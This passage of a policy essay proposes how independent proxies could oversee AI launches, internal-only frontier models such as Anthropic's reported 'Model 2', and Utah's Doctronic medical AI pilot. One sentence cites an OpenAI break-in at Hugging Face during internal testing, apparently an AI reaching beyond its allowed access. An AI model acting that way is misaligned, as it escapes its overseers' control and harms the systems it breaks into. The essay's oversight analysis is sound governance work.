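A refusal should lapse after six months unless there is new evidence, because publishing a model adds less danger once equally capable weights are available elsewhere. The strongest objection to a national veto is that it does not bind foreign developers. If one of them publishes a similar model, the veto has protected nobody, and people who cannot afford a subscription, including some of the absent parties, have gone without a free model.

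That objection rules out using the veto against open models in general. It is less convincing for the gravest harms, where a delay of even a few months could give software makers time to repair flaws that the model can find. The protection from the delay depends on how far the developer is ahead of its rivals, and the proxy should have to estimate that lead before refusing.

### Overseeing a model that stays inside the company

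A proxy can't contest a launch if the company never releases the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, supports Anthropic's point.

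Outsiders may hear about an unreleased model only after staff have come to rely on it. In August, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release but its staff already used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A proxy whose power began with a release would have had no say over Model 2, so when that power begins should depend on what the company lets a model do.

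A long pause might not produce much evidence. Anthropic reported that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Two weeks should be enough to read logs and cut off a model's access after an incident, but better tests would take much longer to build. For concerns that take longer to resolve, the company should have to answer the proxy in writing. Some answers would need to stay confidential, but the proxy could publish a summary.

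The strongest objection to this arrangement is that the company controls what the proxy sees. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Requiring the company to notify the proxy of every version would overwhelm the proxy with paperwork, but requiring notice of only the important ones would let the company decide which those are. The proxy's power to pause could make managers even less candid, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

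Confidential access to staff is the best available answer, because employees know which models matter. The people who spoke to Mills may be more worried than their colleagues, so a proxy should check their claims against the logs. Even then, a company determined to hide a model could probably do so for a while. The proxy for internal models is needed partly because, without one, the veto over publication would give developers a reason to keep their strongest models where nobody outside can examine them.

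### What an adviser needs without a veto

Many proxies will only be able to advise. For their advice to be useful, they need at least early notice, access to test results, a published response and protection from dismissal. The dispute over the Doctronic pilot shows how the first three work.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot approve a pilot alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, which for Doctronic was the state's professional licensing division. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises that division, complained that it heard about the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires clinical reassessment and urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. By then, the state could not take the advice without halting a service that patients were already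 using. A proxy should hear of a plan before the decision-maker signs a contract or announces a date.

The next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, but the state itself had consulted them. They also offered the board pilot data, including how often the AI and the physicians agreed, and a chance to comment on future proposals. Advisers should have access to such results without needing an invitation, because it lets them make arguments that officials can check.

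The letter was a prompt and specific published answer. Its main reason for refusing was that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That was a good reason in April, but it will no longer be true if the pilot reaches its third phase, when physicians would check only a random sample. An adviser should be able to demand a new answer when the facts supporting the old one change.

Advisers need protection from dismissal, or they could lose the other conditions after their first unwelcome report. An adviser should have a fixed term, with a budget that the decision-maker cannot cut during that term, and should stay in office until a successor arrives. This last rule would have prevented the long vacancy in Israel. Somebody must still be able to remove an adviser for misconduct or incompetence, as South Africa's parliament did with its Public Protector. In the county, the board or a court should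 hold that power, never the director of the agency whose system the advocate is criticising.
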